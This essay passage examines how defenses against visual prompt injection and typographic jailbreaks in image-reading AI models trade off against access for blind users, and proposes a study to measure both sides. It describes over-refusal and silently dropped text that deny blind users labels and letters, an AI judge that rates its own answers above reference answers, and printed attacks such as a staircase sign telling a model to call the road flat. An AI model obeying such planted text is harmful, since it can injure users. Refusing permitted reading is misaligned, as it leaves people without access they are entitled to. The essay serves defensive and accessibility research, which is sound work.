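A defense can also affect some groups more than others because they ask for different things. Suppose one user in 100 is blind and all users make equally many requests. Suppose also that 30% of blind users' harmless requests are borderline, because they involve sensitive subjects such as medicines and private mail, compared with 3% for everyone else. If the defense adds refusals for half of these borderline requests, refusals rise by 15 points for blind users and 1.5 points for the others. The average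 rises by only about 1.6 points, so a developer who tracked only the average would hardly notice the effect on blind users. These shares are invented, and a developer would need usage records to replace them.

### What a single ratio hides

The formula counts every harmful completion as equally bad. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested printed attacks on models that read photographs from smart glasses in *Devil in the Lens*. One attack used a sign near a staircase that told the model to answer that the road ahead is flat. Another told the model to use a toxic word. Each counts as one successful attack, but the first could make a blind person fall down the stairs. A sighted person wearing the same glasses would probably see the stairs.

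The harm from refusing to read an image for a blind user also varies. If a model won't name a breakfast cereal, the user is inconvenienced, but if it won't read a dose, they may go without medicine or be tempted to guess.

The formula doesn't count silent omissions. A filter that deletes a sentence and lets the model answer causes no refusal, so its measured cost and k* are both zero. Yet people surveyed for *It's trained by non-disabled people* rated missing critical information as the most frequent error in AI descriptions of products, and more than half said they rarely or never checked a description with a sighted person. Omissions therefore need a separate weight, probably a heavier one than refusals.

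A refusal does more harm when the user has no other way to get the text. The same survey shows why a human reader isn't always a substitute. When personal privacy mattered most, 56% would usually or almost always use only AI, while 54% leaned towards human help when safety mattered most. A prescription for a condition that someone hides from their family raises both concerns. A refusal also prevents little misuse if the dangerous information is easy to find, a factor that Zhang and colleagues point out they left out of their calculation.

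The ratio also doesn't show whether the people who lose access are the ones being protected. With visual prompt injection, a user could reasonably decide for herself how much access to give up for protection, since she usually bears both the harm and the lost access. With a typographic jailbreak, people who need harmless text read aloud often lose access in order to protect third parties. They can't consent to a risk on other people's behalf, but nobody has asked them to accept the lost access either.

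### A study that would measure both sides

A fair study would use ordinary things people need to read, such as medicine labels, letters, forms and error screens. The researchers would make two versions of each, identical except that one contains an attack. The clean versions should include genuine instructions, such as "take with food" or "call before Friday". The researchers would write the private letters themselves, with invented names and account numbers, so they would know every character on the page.

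Blind and low-vision participants would photograph the printed items or capture the screens with their own phones, screen readers and usual apps. How they take a photo can affect whether an attack succeeds, as well as whether the text is readable. In Li and colleagues' smart-glasses tests, the attack success rate on the most vulnerable model fell from 67% at one meter to 29% at two and a half. Participants can't switch off a defense inside a commercial app, so the developer would have to supply two versions that differ only in the defense, and participants shouldn't know which one they have.

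The researchers could then run each saved image through both versions again. Both would receive the same picture, so the effect of a shaky hand wouldn't be mistaken for that of the defense. They could repeat each run to measure how much the answers vary by chance. The live sessions would still be necessary, because saved images don't show how long a person spent or what they did after a refusal.

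The attackers should know how the defense works and have a fixed number of attempts to get around it. The results should include success rates after one attempt and after many, because some real attackers get only one chance. Jailbreaks and misleading labels would need separate tests, since success means something different in each.

| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| Exact transcription | Whether doses, dates, names, account numbers and web addresses match the original character for character |
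| Omissions | Every missing line, and whether the app announced that something was missing |
| Refusals | Full and partial refusals, and whether a second request worked |
| Time | Minutes from the first photograph to an answer the participant accepts |
| Human help | Whether the participant needed it, could get it and had to reveal anything private |

Transcripts need exact scoring because ordinary scores can hide dangerous errors. In one of their reading tests, Lu and colleagues gave partial credit for answers spelled almost correctly. Under that scoring, reading "100 mg" as "200 mg" would earn 83%, because only one of the six characters is wrong. Partial credit is useful for comparing models, but it shouldn't be used to judge whether a transcribed medicine label is safe to rely on.

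An AI judge would be a poor replacement for a comparison with the original text. *VIABLE* tested seven models as judges by planting a known fault in each answer. Even with two guesses, the best judge identified the fault 52.6% of the time, and omitted evidence was among the hardest faults to find. That judge also rated its own answer above the reference answer in 94% of comparisons, so a developer shouldn't let a model grade its own answers.

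Even a perfect transcript can mislead someone who hears it through a screen reader. *Broken Access* found that some look-alike web addresses scored a 100% match in pronunciation. The researchers should also ask participants what they heard and what they would do next.

The study should report results separately for blind, low-vision and sighted people, and for beginners and experienced users. In interviews for *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, people with more experience of AI descriptions knew more about the common errors in them. Accuracy also varies by language. For *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) translated blind people's questions about their photographs into 34 languages. The accuracy of PaliGemma, the best model in English,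 fell from 75.6% to 16.9%. PaliGemma had been trained on images from the same collection, which is a good reason to take new photographs for the study.

Measuring rare errors would require a large study. If a defense silently drops a line from one document in 100, then 20 participants with 30 documents each would encounter about six omissions in total, too few to compare blind and low-vision users.

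### Published methods to build on

The best model for the human part of the study is a phone scam experiment by Sharevski, Evans and colleagues (2024), *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*. The researchers called 36 legally blind and 36 sighted people without telling them it was a test. Some heard a simulated scam with no warning, while others first heard a short spoken warning or a longer one that explained the scam. The researchers recorded who pressed 1, as the caller demanded. Afterwards, they explained the study and asked for consent.

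Only two people pressed 1. Both were blind and had heard the longer warning, but one had trouble with a screen reader and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time. Nobody who heard the scam without a warning pressed 1, so the experiment couldn't show that the warnings prevented anything, although the researchers conclude that they work. Likewise, a study of image attacks needs attacks that sometimes succeed when the defense is off.

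Sharevski and colleagues also found an access problem that a test on sighted people would have missed. When a phone company wrongly labels a legitimate call "Scam Likely", screen readers may not speak the caller's number, leaving a blind person no way to recognize the caller and accept the call.

*It's trained by non-disabled people* provides the closest benchmark for photographs, with 1,859 pictures that blind people took of household products. Four researchers checked 7,436 descriptions by hand for the product, brand and variety. GPT-4.1 identified 98.5% of the products in clear pictures, but 74.9% in pictures with problems such as blur or bad framing and 69.4% in those with more than one problem. If blur also makes a defense's errors more common, testing it only on clear pictures could make it look much less harmful than it is. The benchmark has no attacks or defenses, and it excludes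 screenshots and printed papers because the correct answers were often hard to verify. Researchers testing defenses could avoid that difficulty by writing the documents themselves.

The benchmark by Waseda and colleagues covers both reading and resistance to attack. Its scoring could be used for questions about objects, but the benchmark includes no blind participants, letters or forms.

*Devil in the Lens* covers the physical attacks. Li and colleagues took more than 200 pictures of printed instructions through smart glasses, then tested a filter that extracts text, scores each piece for suspicion from 0 to 1 and blurs anything above 0.7. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the filter cut the success rate of the staircase attack from 100% to 15%. They call the filter's effect on normal use "limited" but report no measurement of how well models read harmless signs with it on, so the numerator of the break-even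 ratio is unknown.

### The case for counting rare severe harms heavily

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats a response as a policy because many people send similar messages. It suggests imagining 1,000 people sending the same message. It argues that some tasks are so dangerous that a model should decline them even if only one person in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others.

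The formula can account for this. If one request in a million is harmful and the ratio is 2.83, a harmful completion would have to be 2.8 million times worse than a false refusal to justify the defense. Help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people might meet that standard. Severe harms are often irreversible, whereas a person who is refused can usually try again. A test with 100 harmful requests is also unlikely to include the one that would lead to a disaster, so measured averages may understate the danger.

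The weakness of this argument is that people can imagine a catastrophe behind almost any request. Anthropic limits this problem by considering how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether the information is freely available. Anthropic also rejects treating an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. Its example is someone who asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are curious or careful, and the answer helps them stay safe, so the model should probably give it.

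A bottle of bleach often carries the same warning. A sighted person can read it directly, while a blind person who photographs the bottle depends on whether a model will read out text about chemicals. The risk of severe harm is a good reason for strict rules on detailed help with a few very dangerous tasks, but a much weaker reason to be suspicious of labels, letters and other text in images generally.

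### The case for a minimum level of access

Averaging across users can let small benefits to many people outweigh a large loss to a few. If one user in 100 is blind and a filter makes an app useless to blind users, the average loss is one percentage point. Making the product slightly safer for the other 99 could offset that loss in the average. Supporters of a minimum level of access would rule out this tradeoff because they think people need to read their own medicine labels and mail to live independently, and that other people's convenience can't compensate for losing that ability.

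Developers can set such limits using the Neyman-Pearson criterion, which Provost and Fawcett describe. They first fix the highest acceptable false positive rate, then choose the detector that catches the most attacks within that limit. The limit could apply to each group of users instead of the average, and it could be stricter for medicine labels than for advertisements. BrowseSafe-Guard's false positive rate of 6.1% would exceed a limit of 1%. Its developers would have to make it less sensitive and accept more missed attacks, or find a response to alarms that doesn't take the text away.

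The main objection to a fixed limit on refusals is that it doesn't account for the harm a filter prevents. Suppose a filter keeps ten blind people from walking into danger but causes one more refusal than the limit allows. Rejecting the filter would hurt the people the limit is supposed to help. The exact number is also hard to justify, since nothing important changes between 1% and 1.1%.

The developer could avoid much of this conflict with a limit on the whole service, guaranteeing that a user can always get the exact words on request, even when the main assistant refuses to act on them. Reading a transcript aloud can't open a door or transfer money. The app would report that the sign by the staircase contains an instruction to describe the road as flat. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the false answer without attributing it to the text, so a clearly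 attributed reading wouldn't count as a success.

The guarantee would have to work without a human reading the document, because some people choose AI to keep their documents private. It would also have to require the app to tell users about anything it leaves out of an ordinary answer and offer to read it.

People would still disagree about text that is dangerous in itself, such as instructions for making a weapon. A transcript would give a blind person the same access that a sighted person holding the page already has. Someone who puts equal access first would have the app read the page but refuse to explain or complete the instructions. Someone who gives the most weight to rare, severe harms might not let the app read the page at all, because it can't verify who is asking and a transcript could make a barely legible page usable for anyone.
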